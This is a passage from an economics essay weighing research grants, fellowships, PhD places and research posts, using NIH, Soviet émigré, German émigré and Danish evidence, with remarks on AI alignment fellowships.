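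The estimate depends on how well earnings reflect research ability, and a brilliant mathematician at a university may earn less than a mediocre one at a bank. Even so, the estimate weakens the case for both grants and fellowships. Ekerdt and Wu cite Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2020), who found that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark dropped substantially as the country expanded its PhD places after 2002. Akcigit and colleagues also argue that R&D subsidies work less well than standard models predict when the most able people are already in research, and that R&D subsidies are more effective when combined with education subsidies.

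### A larger budget for the same people

Even if the number of researchers stayed the same, the country could get more research by giving money to the people who would use it best. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) tried to estimate how much more. They surveyed professors at about 150 American institutions and asked how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. A professor who would give up a lot of salary for research money presumably expects to do a lot with it.

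Judging by professors' own expectations, a professor at the 90th percentile of productivity within a major field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that moving existing money and time to the most productive professors would increase research as much as a 40 percent rise in funding under the present allocation. That gives some support to the argument, which Romer dismissed, that grants can help by putting scarce scientists to better use.

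The 40 percent is probably too high, though. The professors made hypothetical choices, and their expectations about what they would achieve may be wrong. Bertolotti and colleagues treat their results as plausible upper bounds. A real funder also can't see who the best researchers are. If it could, it would presumably already be giving them the money.

The survey also found that the median professor would give up only 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding. A university recruiting with research money instead of higher pay would therefore have to offer about ten dollars of it for every dollar of salary. This is a rough guide, because the professors already had posts and some funding, and someone with neither might value a research budget more.

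### Hiring AI researchers in competition with companies

None of these studies looks at AI researchers separately, and Goolsbee's defense engineers are an imperfect guide to them. In his data, private companies had to pay more because the government was the large bidder, whereas in AI the large bidders are companies. If they raise pay across the field by half, a public institute with a fixed salary budget can employ a third fewer people at the going rate. The institute can try to hire people who will accept less because they care about the work, but if AI researchers resemble the median professor in the survey, a generous research budget will make up only a small part of the difference in pay.

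Extra public money, however, might barely affect pay if the government funds only a small share of researchers. In David and Hall's model, with η again at 0.3, a government that pays for one researcher in a hundred and raises its budget by 10 percent increases pay by only a third of one percent and its own staff by nearly 10 percent. If it pays for a third of researchers, the same budget increase raises its staff by 3.6 percent and everybody's pay by 6.2 percent.

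The case that applies to AI alignment depends on how easily other machine learning researchers can move into the field, as does the elasticity of supply. If only a few hundred people have the right skills, a modest program could bid up their pay substantially.

Increasing the number of researchers also matters less here than it did for Romer, who wanted more research in total. A government that wants more alignment research can gain by hiring someone who would otherwise have improved a company's products, even if the total number of AI researchers stays the same. It gains much less if that person was already working on alignment at an AI company, because the grant then mostly changes who pays the salary.

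To find out how much alignment funding goes into pay, an economist would need salaries and staff numbers from before and after a large increase in funding, for companies, universities and nonprofits together. The economist would also need to know what the new recruits worked on before. Staff numbers at the groups that received grants would grow whether or not anyone new had started working on alignment.

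## Do fellowships create researchers who would not otherwise exist?

Fellowship programs report how many of their former fellows became professors, won grants or still work in research. These figures are often impressive, but they can mislead funders about a program's effect. Reviewers choose the applicants who look most likely to succeed, and many of those people would have succeeded without the money. The same doubt applies to the alumni lists of AI alignment fellowships.

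The additionality of a fellowship is the difference between two shares. Let $p_1$ be the share of fellows who become researchers, and $p_0$ the share of those same people who would have become researchers anyway. If a fellowship costs *c*, then

$$\text{cost per additional researcher} = \frac{c}{p_1 - p_0}$$

A list of successful alumni can show the share of fellows who became researchers, $p_1$, but not the share who would have done so without the fellowship, $p_0$, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose two programs each spend 50,000 dollars per fellow. The first picks top graduates. Of every 100 fellows, 80 become researchers, but 75 would have done so anyway, so the program adds five researchers at a million dollars each. The second picks people who were heading for other careers. Only 40 of every 100 become researchers, so its alumni record looks half as good, but just 10 would have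 done so without the fellowship. It adds 30 researchers at about 167,000 dollars each.

Comparing winners with rejected applicants helps isolate a fellowship's effect, but can still overstate it if the winners were already improving faster. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared young Russian medical researchers who won a presidential grant with those who applied and lost. The winners showed no extra growth in articles, citations or higher doctorates. Pooling the Russian data with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small positive effect. The paper attributes this effect to "maturation", meaning that young scientists who already published often went on to publish more as their careers advanced, and were also more likely to win.

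A lottery like the one Romer proposed would solve the problem. Without one, economists can sometimes use the funder's own cutoff.

### Just inside and just outside the cutoff

At NIH, panels of outside scientists score each application. In the simplest case, each of the agency's institutes then funds applications in order of score until its money runs out. An applicant who narrowly gets funded should be almost as good as one who narrowly misses, so a later difference between them is probably due to the money. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study both kinds of NIH funding from 1980 to 2000.

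In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) examined every application for an R01, the standard NIH grant for one investigator's project. Winning an R01, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7 percent. Their companion study, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), examined applications for postdoctoral fellowships. A fellowship also led to about one additional publication in five years, but that was a 20 percent increase for postdocs.

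The fellowship costs far less. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, put the average cost of one award in 2008 at $48,998. That is evidently the cost of a single year, since NIH spent $751 million that year on 16,370 trainees of all kinds, or about $46,000 each. A fellow can keep the award for up to three years, for a total of about $147,000.

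| | Project grant (R01) | Postdoctoral fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Additional publications in five years | About 1 | About 1 |
| Increase | 7% | 20% |
| Publications without the award (implied) | About 14 | About 5 |
| Cost of the award | $1.7 million | $49,000 for one year, $147,000 for three |
| Additional publications per million dollars | 0.6 | 20 if one year, 7 if three |

On these figures, a million dollars of fellowships produced 12 to 35 times as many additional publications as a million dollars of project grants. The costs may be in different years' prices, but inflation couldn't explain a gap that wide.

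This doesn't mean NIH should turn most of its grants into fellowships, though. An R01 may have a small effect because, as Van Reenen mentions, applicants who just missed one often found money elsewhere. If so, winners' funding advantage was less than $1.7 million. For project grants to match the effect of a three-year fellowship per dollar, the losers would have had to replace about 91 percent of the money. Scientists who publish 14 papers in five years can usually find other funders, but 91 percent is a large share to replace.

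Rejected fellowship applicants also find other support. According to Heggeness and colleagues, they typically take a postdoc job paid from their mentor's project grant, fill a place on a training grant, apply to a foundation or try NIH again, though some leave academic research. When a postdoc wins a fellowship, the mentor saves a salary and can hire someone else, whose papers don't appear in the fellow's record. Replacement funding therefore makes the effect of a fellowship harder to measure, just as it makes an R01 look less effective.

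Fellowships also depend on project grants, which largely pay for the equipment, materials and colleagues in the laboratories where fellows work. One more fellow produced the additional publication in a system full of funded laboratories, so a government that moved its whole budget into fellowships could not expect the same result. A count of the lead scientist's publications also leaves out the training that an R01 pays for.

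Neither study can show what happened to pay, because winners and losers work in the same labor market. Studies of subsidized firms have the same limitation. In the simple model with a single funder, a national expansion would double the fellowships' twelvefold lead if the elasticity of supply is 0.5, and cut it to sixfold if the elasticity is 2. This correction for pay is crude, because a fellowship may help someone publish more without adding anyone to the field. Still, the effect on pay seems unlikely to reverse the ranking.

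### How sharp is the cutoff?

Heggeness and colleagues object to using regression discontinuity for fellowships at all. Two of them worked at NIH when the study began, and they interviewed staff about how the institutes choose fellows. Program officers read the whole application, argue for those that suit their institute's priorities, and sometimes pass over an applicant with a better score for one with a worse score. Between 1996 and 2008, about one applicant in eight received a decision that didn't match their score, and in some rounds it was one in five.

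The method can cope with some of this. Write $Y$ for average publications and $P$ for the share of applicants who receive the award, on either side of the line:

$$\text{effect of the award} = \frac{Y_{\text{inside}} - Y_{\text{outside}}}{P_{\text{inside}} - P_{\text{outside}}}$$

If 90 percent of applicants who just make the funding cutoff win fellowships, compared with 20 percent of those who just miss it, and the first group goes on to publish 0.7 more papers on average, the estimated effect of winning is 0.7 divided by the 0.7 difference in win rates, or one paper. Economists call this method a fuzzy regression discontinuity. It fails where the share of winners barely changes at the cutoff, and an institute that relies heavily on staff discretion may have no meaningful cutoff. Heggeness and colleagues also point out that institutes decide in several rounds a year, while Jacob and Lefgren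 treated each year as a whole. A score that is good enough in one round might miss the cutoff in the next.

These complaints are fair, but seven in eight decisions did follow the score, so the method is still useful. It is also somewhat reassuring that Jacob and Lefgren got about the same answer from an ordinary regression on all applicants, which doesn't depend on a sharp cutoff.

Heggeness and colleagues matched applicants instead. For each winner they looked for losers with similar scores who had applied to the same institute, and who resembled the winner in background. They measured the difference between two applicants, *i* and *j*, by a quantity called the Mahalanobis distance:

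$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^{\top}\, V^{-1}\, (x_i - x_j)}$$

Here *x* lists an applicant's characteristics, such as review score and age, and *V* records how much each one varies and how they vary together. Dividing by *V* puts the characteristics on a common scale, so that a review score running from 100 to 500 doesn't outweigh the others.

They measured whether applicants went on to research careers by whether they had won an R01 four or more years later. A fellowship raised the chance of that by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points. It also raised the chance that someone would apply for NIH funding again by about 10 points. So $p_1 - p_0$ is about 0.05, which means that 100 fellowships produce about five additional R01 winners. Each additional winner costs between 0.8 million dollars, if fellowships last one year, and 3.2 million, if they last three. NIH also gets the fellows' work in the meantime,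 so not all of that money is the price of a career, but the figure is still far above 49,000 dollars.

Even five in 100 may be too high. The estimate was 6.0 points when they matched applicants on background without the review score, and it fell to 4.6 when they added the score and required the same institute. As a check, they confirmed that the fellowship had no apparent effect on things that had already happened, such as the field of an applicant's doctorate. They also argue that any remaining difference between winners and losers must have been invisible to the institutes too, and so can't have affected who won. That seems wrong, because reviewers and staff saw references and research plans, while the data held scores, degrees and demographics. When staff passed over an applicant with a better score, it was presumably because of something they had read.

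A more basic problem with counting R01s is that NIH can award only as many as its budget allows, and a fellowship doesn't enlarge that budget. If a former fellow wins an R01, some other scientist probably goes without. The fellowship has changed who runs a laboratory, perhaps for the better, but it may not have increased the number of laboratories in the country. The rise in applications is better evidence that fellows stay in biomedical research, though it leaves out anyone who does research at a company.

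### A late stage at which to recruit

The weak effect on careers is less surprising given who applies. Applicants for postdoctoral fellowships have already finished a doctorate and found a sponsor. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* cites a study which found that biomedical scientists who took a postdoc earned less over their lifetimes than those who skipped it. Most people who apply despite the lower earnings have already decided to be researchers.

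Applicants for these fellowships have other routes into a postdoc. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and new fellowship applications fell from about 2,100 in 1998 to about 1,500 in 2002. Heggeness and colleagues suggest that the larger budget created more postdoc jobs on project grants. If so, many applicants regarded a fellowship and a job as alternatives, and winning a fellowship mainly gave them more freedom to choose what to work on. That freedom may explain why winners published more, even if the fellowships didn't lead anyone to become a scientist who wouldn't have otherwise.

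It isn't clear that fellows get better training, either. Blume-Kohout (2016), which Heggeness and colleagues summarize, used a census of American doctorates to compare graduate students by their source of support. Students with research assistantships were more successful at getting research-focused jobs than those on fellowships or training grants. Professors may hire the students who are keenest on research, so the comparison doesn't prove that assistantships work better. But it doesn't support the idea that money must go directly to students to produce researchers.

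### Doctors who might have gone to Vietnam

Fellowships seem to have done much more for people with an attractive career elsewhere. During the Vietnam War the United States drafted doctors, and a small number of newly qualified physicians could serve by joining a research training program at NIH instead. Critics called these doctors the Yellow Berets. The draft gave able young doctors a strong reason to apply whether or not they had planned to do research, and their usual alternative was treating patients.

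Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2021), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied to an NIH training program between 1965 and 1975. They compared participants with applicants who passed the first round of screening but whom NIH did not choose, adjusting for differences in their records. Participants were twice as likely to take a research-focused position after training and considerably less likely to move into purely clinical work later. They also accumulated publications, citations and grants at a much higher rate over their careers.

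If the comparison is sound, half of the participants who took research positions would not have done so without the program. That is a far larger effect than five more R01s for every 100 fellowships. The doctors learned research in NIH's own laboratories, alongside full-time researchers, so they got much more than a stipend.

Part of the gap may be due to selection, because NIH chose among the applicants who had passed the screening, and its scientists could notice curiosity or drive that records don't show. The program would be hard to repeat, since no modern funder can offer an exemption from wartime service. But other programs could likewise train capable people who are early in their careers and would not go into research by default.

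### Does a bigger stipend bring in more people?

A funder can also try to attract undecided students by paying more. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2005), in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, studied records of more than 200,000 applicants to the Graduate Research Fellowship, which the US National Science Foundation has awarded to beginning graduate students since 1952. Over half a century, they found, more students applied when the stipend was higher relative to what graduates could earn elsewhere. They concluded that the number of highly skilled applicants responded strongly enough to the stipend's value that a larger one could attract some outstanding students who would otherwise choose other careers.

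This is evidence that the supply of researchers responds to money, as Romer's proposal for new fellowships required. But a higher stipend also gives physics students who were always going to do a doctorate more reason to apply, so some of the new applicants would have become scientists anyway. Others would have done a doctorate on an assistantship if they hadn't won a fellowship. The increase in applicants is therefore an upper limit on the number of people the money drew into science through the competition, and the true number could be much lower. A better estimate would require knowing whether more Americans started doctorates in the years when the stipend was high, after accounting for other influences on enrollment.

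A larger stipend could still be worthwhile if it attracts strong students who would otherwise have gone into law or finance. If they replace weaker students, the research improves even though the number of fellows stays the same. With a fixed budget, however, larger stipends mean fewer fellowships.

### Opening places to people who had none

Governments have added researchers on a larger scale by expanding universities. Finland expanded its technical universities rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s, and young people who grew up near one became more likely to be engineers. Toivanen and Väänänen (2016), as summarized by Van Reenen, estimate that three new technical universities increased Finnish inventors' US patents by about 20 percent.

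Distance to a university is a useful basis for comparison because few families in the 1950s chose their town with a future engineering school in mind. Someone who became an engineer because the school opened an hour away rather than a day away is an additional engineer. But professors also do research, sometimes with local companies, and Van Reenen warns that a university may also change local politics and institutions. He and Valero found that places in more than 100 countries had more graduates, more innovation and stronger institutions after a university expansion. Some of the Finnish patents might therefore have come from the new research rather than the new engineers. The total effect may be all that matters to a government deciding whether to build a technical university, but the study doesn't show that fellowships without new buildings and professors would have the same effect.

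Evidence from Norway is similar. Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2018) compared municipalities where the government founded colleges in the 1970s with artificial comparison groups built from municipalities that got none. R&D rose and technical progress sped up about a decade after the founding, but only if the college focused on science and technology.

The Italian change in entry requirements comes closest to isolating the effect of more graduates, because the universities already existed. It opened science and engineering degrees to pupils from technical secondary schools. Hardly any of them could have taken these degrees otherwise, so nearly all the degrees they earned must have been additional. The rise in innovation that Bianchi and Giorcelli (2019) found is therefore good evidence for supply-side policy, even though some of the graduates went into finance.

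Leakage raises the cost of each additional researcher. If a quarter of the additional graduates do research, each additional researcher costs four times as much as each additional graduate. The others may earn good salaries and be useful to their employers, but that gives the government little reason to subsidize them. Van Reenen regards leakage as a general weakness of policies that increase supply without paying for R&D itself. A country that opens thousands of engineering places cannot control whether banks hire the engineers.

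### Are the additional researchers any good?

After Denmark expanded its PhD places, the average IQ of new students fell. This fits the usual economic account, in which the people a small incentive can sway have the least to contribute, and someone as talented as Einstein would do physics anyway.

Bell and colleagues (2019), including Van Reenen, give a reason to doubt this. They linked the records of about 1.2 million American inventors to tax data and found that children born into the richest 1 percent of families were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the bottom half. Math scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap. Where children grew up also mattered. About 5.5 in 1,000 children from the San Jose area, in Silicon Valley, became inventors, compared with about 1 in 1,000 from Brownsville, Texas. Children who became inventors tended to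 work on technologies common where they grew up, and girls were more likely to become inventors if they grew up near female inventors.

If children follow the examples they see, many gifted people have never considered a career in research. Recruiting them need not lower the average quality of researchers. Bell and colleagues estimate that removing such barriers could quadruple American innovation. No known policy would remove them all, so the estimate is best read as a measure of how much talent is missing.

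Fellowships come too late to reach most of these people, though. Among students at the same college, parental income hardly affects who becomes an inventor. Income matters earlier, mostly by keeping poorer children out of the colleges that produce inventors. In Boston, Cohodes (2020) found that putting pupils with high test scores into advanced classes from about age nine or ten raised college enrollment by 15 percentage points, mainly among Black and Latino pupils. Enrolling in college is a long way from a career in research, but this effect is larger than any effect a postdoctoral fellowship has had on the chance of winning an R01.

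### Commitment works against additionality

Funders dislike leakage, and the easiest way to reduce it is to choose people who are sure to stay, but those people would probably have stayed without a fellowship. In the invented example, the star program lost only 20 of its 100 fellows to other work and the rival program lost 60, yet the rival added six times as many researchers. A low leakage rate alone can't show whether a program trains people well or pays people who needed no persuading. Requiring fellows to do research afterwards keeps some people in research who would have left, but it also deters applicants who aren't yet certain, who are the ones a fellowship could have won over.

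NIH's scoring system tends to favor applicants who are already committed to research. An applicant's academic record, publications and references help predict success, but they are little help in judging whether the fellowship will make the difference. In Heggeness and colleagues' data, applicants with a medical degree won less often than those with a PhD, and those who had held an NIH traineeship as graduate students won more often. Yet the experience of the Yellow Berets suggests that doctors may have been the people whose careers a fellowship could change most.

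Fellowships that go to the highest-ranked applicants late in their training mostly reward people already committed to research. They can still be worth paying for, because they give promising scientists more freedom and lead them to publish more, at a modest price. To add researchers, a government would do better to open places to people who previously couldn't get one, or to train able people while they are still choosing a career and have good alternatives. It would have to accept that many of them will leave.

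Asking applicants what they would do without the money would be unreliable, because they would soon learn to claim they had attractive job offers elsewhere. It would be safer to decide eligibility by facts the funder can check, such as an applicant's current job or degree subject, or how few researchers their college usually produces.

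## What happens when trained researchers outnumber the posts?

A fellowship can draw someone into research without increasing the amount of research done, if no employer has a post for them afterwards. The newcomer may take a job that another researcher would have had, wait in temporary work, or leave. This is the main objection to supply-side subsidies. The case for them assumes that employers hire more researchers when researchers become cheaper. If the number of posts is fixed, employers don't respond to pay (η is zero), and a larger pool doesn't raise the number of employed researchers, whatever the elasticity of supply.

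The number of posts in university mathematics departments depends more on teaching needs and the dean's budget than on what a mathematician costs. In the early 1990s, these departments faced a sudden increase in the supply of mathematicians that had cost American taxpayers nothing.

### The Soviet mathematicians

For most of the Soviet period, the authorities opened letters to and from abroad, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish outside the country. As a result, Soviet and American mathematicians came to concentrate on different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

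Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied how American mathematicians fared after Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States. The émigrés were few beside the more than 29,000 Americans who had published between 1970 and 1989, but from 1992 to 2008 they averaged 27 papers each, against 7 for the Americans. Their output soon reached about 12 percent of what everyone else in America published in the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest, but stayed below 4 percent in the ten where American mathematics had been relatively strongest.

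For each American, Borjas and Doran measured how closely the spread of that person's earlier papers across 63 fields matched the Soviet spread. They then estimated

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \alpha_t + \beta X_{it} + \theta\,(T_t \times O_i) + e_{it}$$

Here *y* is the number of papers mathematician *i* published in year *t*, *O* is the overlap with Soviet research, and *T* is 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before. The α terms remove fixed differences between people and anything that affected all mathematicians in a given year, and *X* controls for experience. So θ is the change in yearly output from 1992 for someone whose work overlapped completely with Soviet research, compared with someone with no overlap.

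With overlap measured as a correlation, θ was −0.13, which means complete overlap would lose an American 2.2 papers over 17 years. The average American published 6.8 papers in that time, so Borjas and Doran put the loss at around a third. But complete overlap was rare, if it existed at all. The highest correlation among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63, and the average for American supervisors of doctoral students was about 0.09. At 0.09, the loss is 0.2 papers, or 3 percent.

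The damage fell mostly on younger mathematicians. Those who had first published after 1980 were 10 percentage points more likely to move elsewhere if their university later hired an émigré, while their older colleagues were no more likely to move than before. Americans who left these universities typically went to institutions that published about 91 percent fewer papers. Young mathematicians with high overlap were also much more likely to stop publishing.

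The end of the Cold War might have reduced interest in Soviet-style subjects even if nobody had emigrated. Borjas and Doran therefore allowed for separate year-to-year changes in each field, and still found the loss.

New ideas did reach the Americans. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet visitor was helping him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But even the Americans who wrote papers with émigrés did not produce more highly cited work than before, though they avoided the decline that others in their fields suffered.

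### Fixed posts and fixed pages

The number of jobs hardly changed. American departments that award doctorates in mathematics had 6,008 full-time faculty with PhDs in 1990–91 and 6,147 in 1994–95, but the leading 82 institutions lost more than a hundred. Citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13 percent of new faculty jobs in 1991–92, while unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, and all of them refused.

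Mathematicians also compete for space in journals and for the attention of leaders in their field. India received only eight émigrés, yet Indian mathematicians in Soviet-style fields also published less after 1992. Across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, output in these fields fell further where more émigrés settled, and where mathematicians published in the same journals as foreigners. This comparison covers only ten countries, but it suggests that competition for a fixed number of journal pages can displace people even where nobody competes for their jobs.

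To see what happened to total output, Borjas and Doran used the Americans' records up to 1991 to predict how many papers the group would have published without the influx.

| Papers per year, 1992–99 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
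| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The Americans published about 600 fewer papers a year than predicted, and the émigrés' papers offset 371 of those. The remaining gap is small enough to be chance. The prediction is not very reliable, though, since it was too low by 352 papers for the Americans whom the émigrés should have affected least.

A second calculation, running to 2008, gives a more favorable estimate of the émigrés' effect. Americans published 149 fewer papers a year than predicted and the émigrés added 433, so the total was 284 higher, or about 4 percent. Borjas and Doran stress that this increase isn't statistically significant, though it falls just short. On these figures, about a third of the émigrés' output replaced American work.

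### The German chemists

Sixty years earlier, Jewish chemists whom the Nazis had driven from their posts brought their expertise to the United States. In *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared patents by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting in the émigrés' fields rose by 31 percent after 1933 and stayed higher into the 1950s, according to the NBER's 2014 summary of the paper, titled *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States*.

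The émigrés might have ended up in fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore used the fields of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed to predict where émigrés would have an influence, because the Nazis' reasons for dismissing a chemist had nothing to do with his field's prospects in America. This method gave an estimated increase of 71 percent, according to a summary by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, so the simpler comparison probably understates the émigrés' effect.

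The increase came from people who entered these fields after the émigrés arrived, while inventors already in them did not become more productive. If some of the entrants would otherwise have patented in one of the comparison fields, the national gain was smaller than the estimates suggest.

### Why did the two groups have such different effects?

Van Reenen suggests that the mathematicians' losses may reflect special features of academic publishing, where journals and departments can't grow quickly. The mathematicians were competing for university posts and journal pages, which Borjas and Doran counted. But the patent office doesn't set a quota, so one chemist's patent seldom prevents another's unless both have invented the same thing. Chemists could also work for companies, which can hire whenever they expect a new product to be profitable.

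Borjas and Doran compare predicted and actual total output, so Van Reenen's further claim that they don't estimate the effect on it isn't quite right. But their totals cover only the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990. They leave out anyone who started later, and the whole gain in chemistry came from new people. The two studies agree that established researchers gained little or nothing.

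Borjas and Doran have some evidence on newcomers to mathematics. Doctoral students whose supervisor was an émigré went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only 3 percent of students had an émigré supervisor, and students of Americans in Soviet-style fields did worse than before. The average student published slightly less as a result. A large hidden gain among newcomers therefore seems unlikely, although these figures don't show whether more people chose to study mathematics.

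The two cases show that the objection holds only in some settings. Extra researchers mostly displaced others in a system with fixed places, but they added to output when employers and inventors could make room for them.

### Project grants also produce too many PhDs

American universities produced a surplus of scientists even without immigrants. Romer counted people working at universities who had earned a doctorate in natural science or engineering within the previous three years. There were about 17,000 in the early 1980s, and about half had faculty jobs. By 1995 there were 23,000, but still about 8,500 had faculty jobs. The entire increase was in postdocs and other nonfaculty jobs.

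The backlog of researchers waiting for permanent posts was worst in the life sciences, according to National Research Council figures that Romer cites. In 1973, 6 percent of PhDs were still postdocs three or four years after finishing. By 1995 it was 29 percent. The share without a permanent full-time job in science five or six years after the degree rose from 11 to 39 percent. The typical PhD took eight years, two more than in 1970.

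Romer blames the surplus on the growth of federal money for university research, not on fellowships. Professors used the money to hire graduate students, so research assistantships supported a growing share of doctoral students while the share on federal fellowships stayed at about 10 percent. The life sciences, where research money grew fastest, had the longest waits.

Laboratories use project grants to take on as many assistants as they need now, so they can train far more people than will ever find posts. A professor who always has three doctoral students, each taking six years, will train 15 PhDs in a 30-year career. If the number of professors stays the same, one of the 15 can replace the professor and the other 14 must find different work.

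A growing budget can hide a surplus of trained researchers for a while, because new laboratories need new professors. When the NIH budget leveled off after doubling, many scientists who had trained during the boom were still looking for their own grants.

A National Research Council report recommended slowing the growth in the number of life science graduate students and moving money from assistantships to training grants. Romer, who thought industry was still short of researchers, concluded from the same evidence that a surplus in one field was a poor reason to train fewer scientists in all of them. He pointed out that job prospects in engineering and computer science were still good.

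Postdocs do research while they wait for a post, so that time isn't wasted. A funder may even get more research for its money this way. But the postdocs are paid little and start their careers late, and able undergraduates who notice this may choose another career.

### Who gains from cheaper scientists?

Colin Macilwain argued in *Nature* that government efforts to interest schoolchildren in science harm the field by inflating the supply of scientists, which lets employers pay less. He put the cost of these efforts at perhaps 600 dollars for each child who passes through the American education system. In his view, companies support such programs because the programs save them money.

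In *Leave science careers to the market?*, Hill agrees that the argument deserves attention but sees practical problems with acting on it. Salaries would take a long time to recover, and if only one country stopped promoting science careers, companies would fill their vacancies from abroad. Many school programs also aim to teach science to children who will never work in it, which Hill considers arguably the more important purpose.

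Macilwain is right that a larger supply lowers pay, but Van Reenen counts this as an advantage because companies can then afford more research. They disagree mainly about whose interests matter. If research benefits many people besides the employer, a government could reasonably accept lower pay for scientists in return for more research, though it should then tell students what to expect. Lower pay is much harder to justify if employers keep the savings and do no more research.

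### Claims of a shortage

Governments often justify training programs by claiming a shortage of scientists. According to Freeman and Salzman's *Introduction to U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy*, economists who examined such claims in the 1990s and early 2000s found that they didn't fit the data on wages, jobs and enrollments. In the 1980s, company leaders and officials, including some at the National Science Foundation, warned of shortages based on misused evidence, and the foundation's head later apologized. Michael Teitelbaum's 2014 history follows such claims through the 2000s. About a third of America's engineering graduates take jobs outside engineering because they find other careers more attractive, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage.

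A shortage can still be real for a few years. When demand jumps, employers can't find enough people at the old pay. Pay rises and more students enroll, but they graduate together several years later and push pay down again. Enrollment then falls, which leads to the next shortage. Freeman described this cycle in 1971. Because of it, a training program begun during a shortage may produce its graduates during a surplus.

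Petroleum engineering went through such a cycle without a government program. Oil companies raised starting pay in the early 2000s after decades of little hiring. By 2012 American universities were producing five times as many petroleum engineers as in 2005–06. Two leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, tried to limit the increase, but other universities took the students. Graduates already outnumbered jobs when the oil price fell.

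If students respond so strongly to pay, employers can get more engineers by paying more, and the government has less reason to subsidize training. This is a problem for Romer's argument, because he thought colleges hardly responded to demand. But engineering takes only a four-year degree and its salaries are well publicized, which makes it easier for students to respond. Supply may respond much more slowly in fields that require a doctorate or that most students have never heard of.

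Knowing that there is no shortage of researchers also isn't enough to decide whether to subsidize them. Employers may fill every post they offer and still offer too few, because they ignore the benefits of research to everyone else. The government then has a reason to want more researchers, but it can't assume that employers will hire them.

### When to pay for both

A funder can check in advance whether its trainees will have somewhere to go. Let *P* be the number of lasting research posts, δ the share that fall vacant each year, and *g* the yearly growth in posts. Let *T* be the number of people who finish training each year, and *q* the share who choose other work anyway. A queue builds up when

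$$(1-q)\,T > (\delta + g)\,P$$

Suppose a field has 1,000 posts, each of which falls vacant every 30 years, so about 33 open up each year. The field trains 40 people a year, and a quarter of them prefer other work, which leaves 30 candidates for 33 posts. If a fellowship program doubles the number of trainees, there are 60 candidates and 27 of them don't get a post. To place them all, the funder must add 27 posts every year. After a decade, the 270 added posts would cost 27 million dollars a year, at 100,000 dollars each. The 40 extra fellowships would cost about 6 million a year, at 147,000 dollars for three years of an NIH fellowship.

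In most fields employers will create some posts without help. Let *f* be the share of extra trainees who find research work without displacing anyone, *c* the cost of training one person, and *K* the cost of a post. Training alone costs *c*/*f* for each additional researcher. While qualified people are waiting, paying for a post adds a researcher for *K*. Training is therefore the cheaper choice if

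$$f > \frac{c}{K}$$

With training at 147,000 dollars and a five-year post at 500,000, the threshold is about 29 percent. Above it, the funder can train people and leave the hiring to others. Below it, posts are the better buy while the queue lasts. Once the queue runs out, the funder has to pay for both, because new posts alone would only bid up pay and new trainees alone would only start another queue. A funder of AI alignment fellowships therefore needs to know how many of its fellows took jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

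## Which policy yields more per dollar, and how soon?

A funder can decide what to buy this year by comparing the cost of a trainee with the cost of a post, but that comparison ignores how able the newcomers are and how many years pass before they make a difference. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato's *Tapping into Talent* (2024; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) includes both in a model of economic growth fitted to Danish records. It compares what the same sum of money would achieve if the government spent it on research, on the cost of doctorates or on new PhD places.

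### Who gets a PhD place

People in the model differ in talent, in their parents' income and in how much they like research. To become a researcher, a person needs a PhD, and universities have a limited number of places, which they give to the ablest applicants. A researcher with talent *z* who buys *a* units of equipment produces this quantity of ideas:

$$q = \varphi\, z^{\lambda} a^{1-\lambda}$$

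Here φ is the general efficiency of research and λ is the share of the work that depends on talent. For Denmark, λ is about 0.72, so equipment accounts for the other 28 percent.

Let *N* be the share of each generation that gets a PhD place, *m* the share that can afford to take one, *r* the share that would rather do research than other work, and $\bar z$ the lowest talent that gets in. Then

$$N = \Pr(z \ge \bar z) \times m \times r$$

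If fewer people can afford a PhD, or fewer want one, universities have to accept weaker students to fill their places.

Akcigit and colleagues assume that talent follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else. The chance that someone's talent exceeds $\bar z$ is then $\bar z^{-k}$, where a lower *k* means a wider gap between the best and the rest. Solving for $\bar z$, and multiplying the number of researchers by their average talent, gives their total talent *T*:

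$$T \propto N^{\,1-1/k}\,(m\,r)^{1/k}$$

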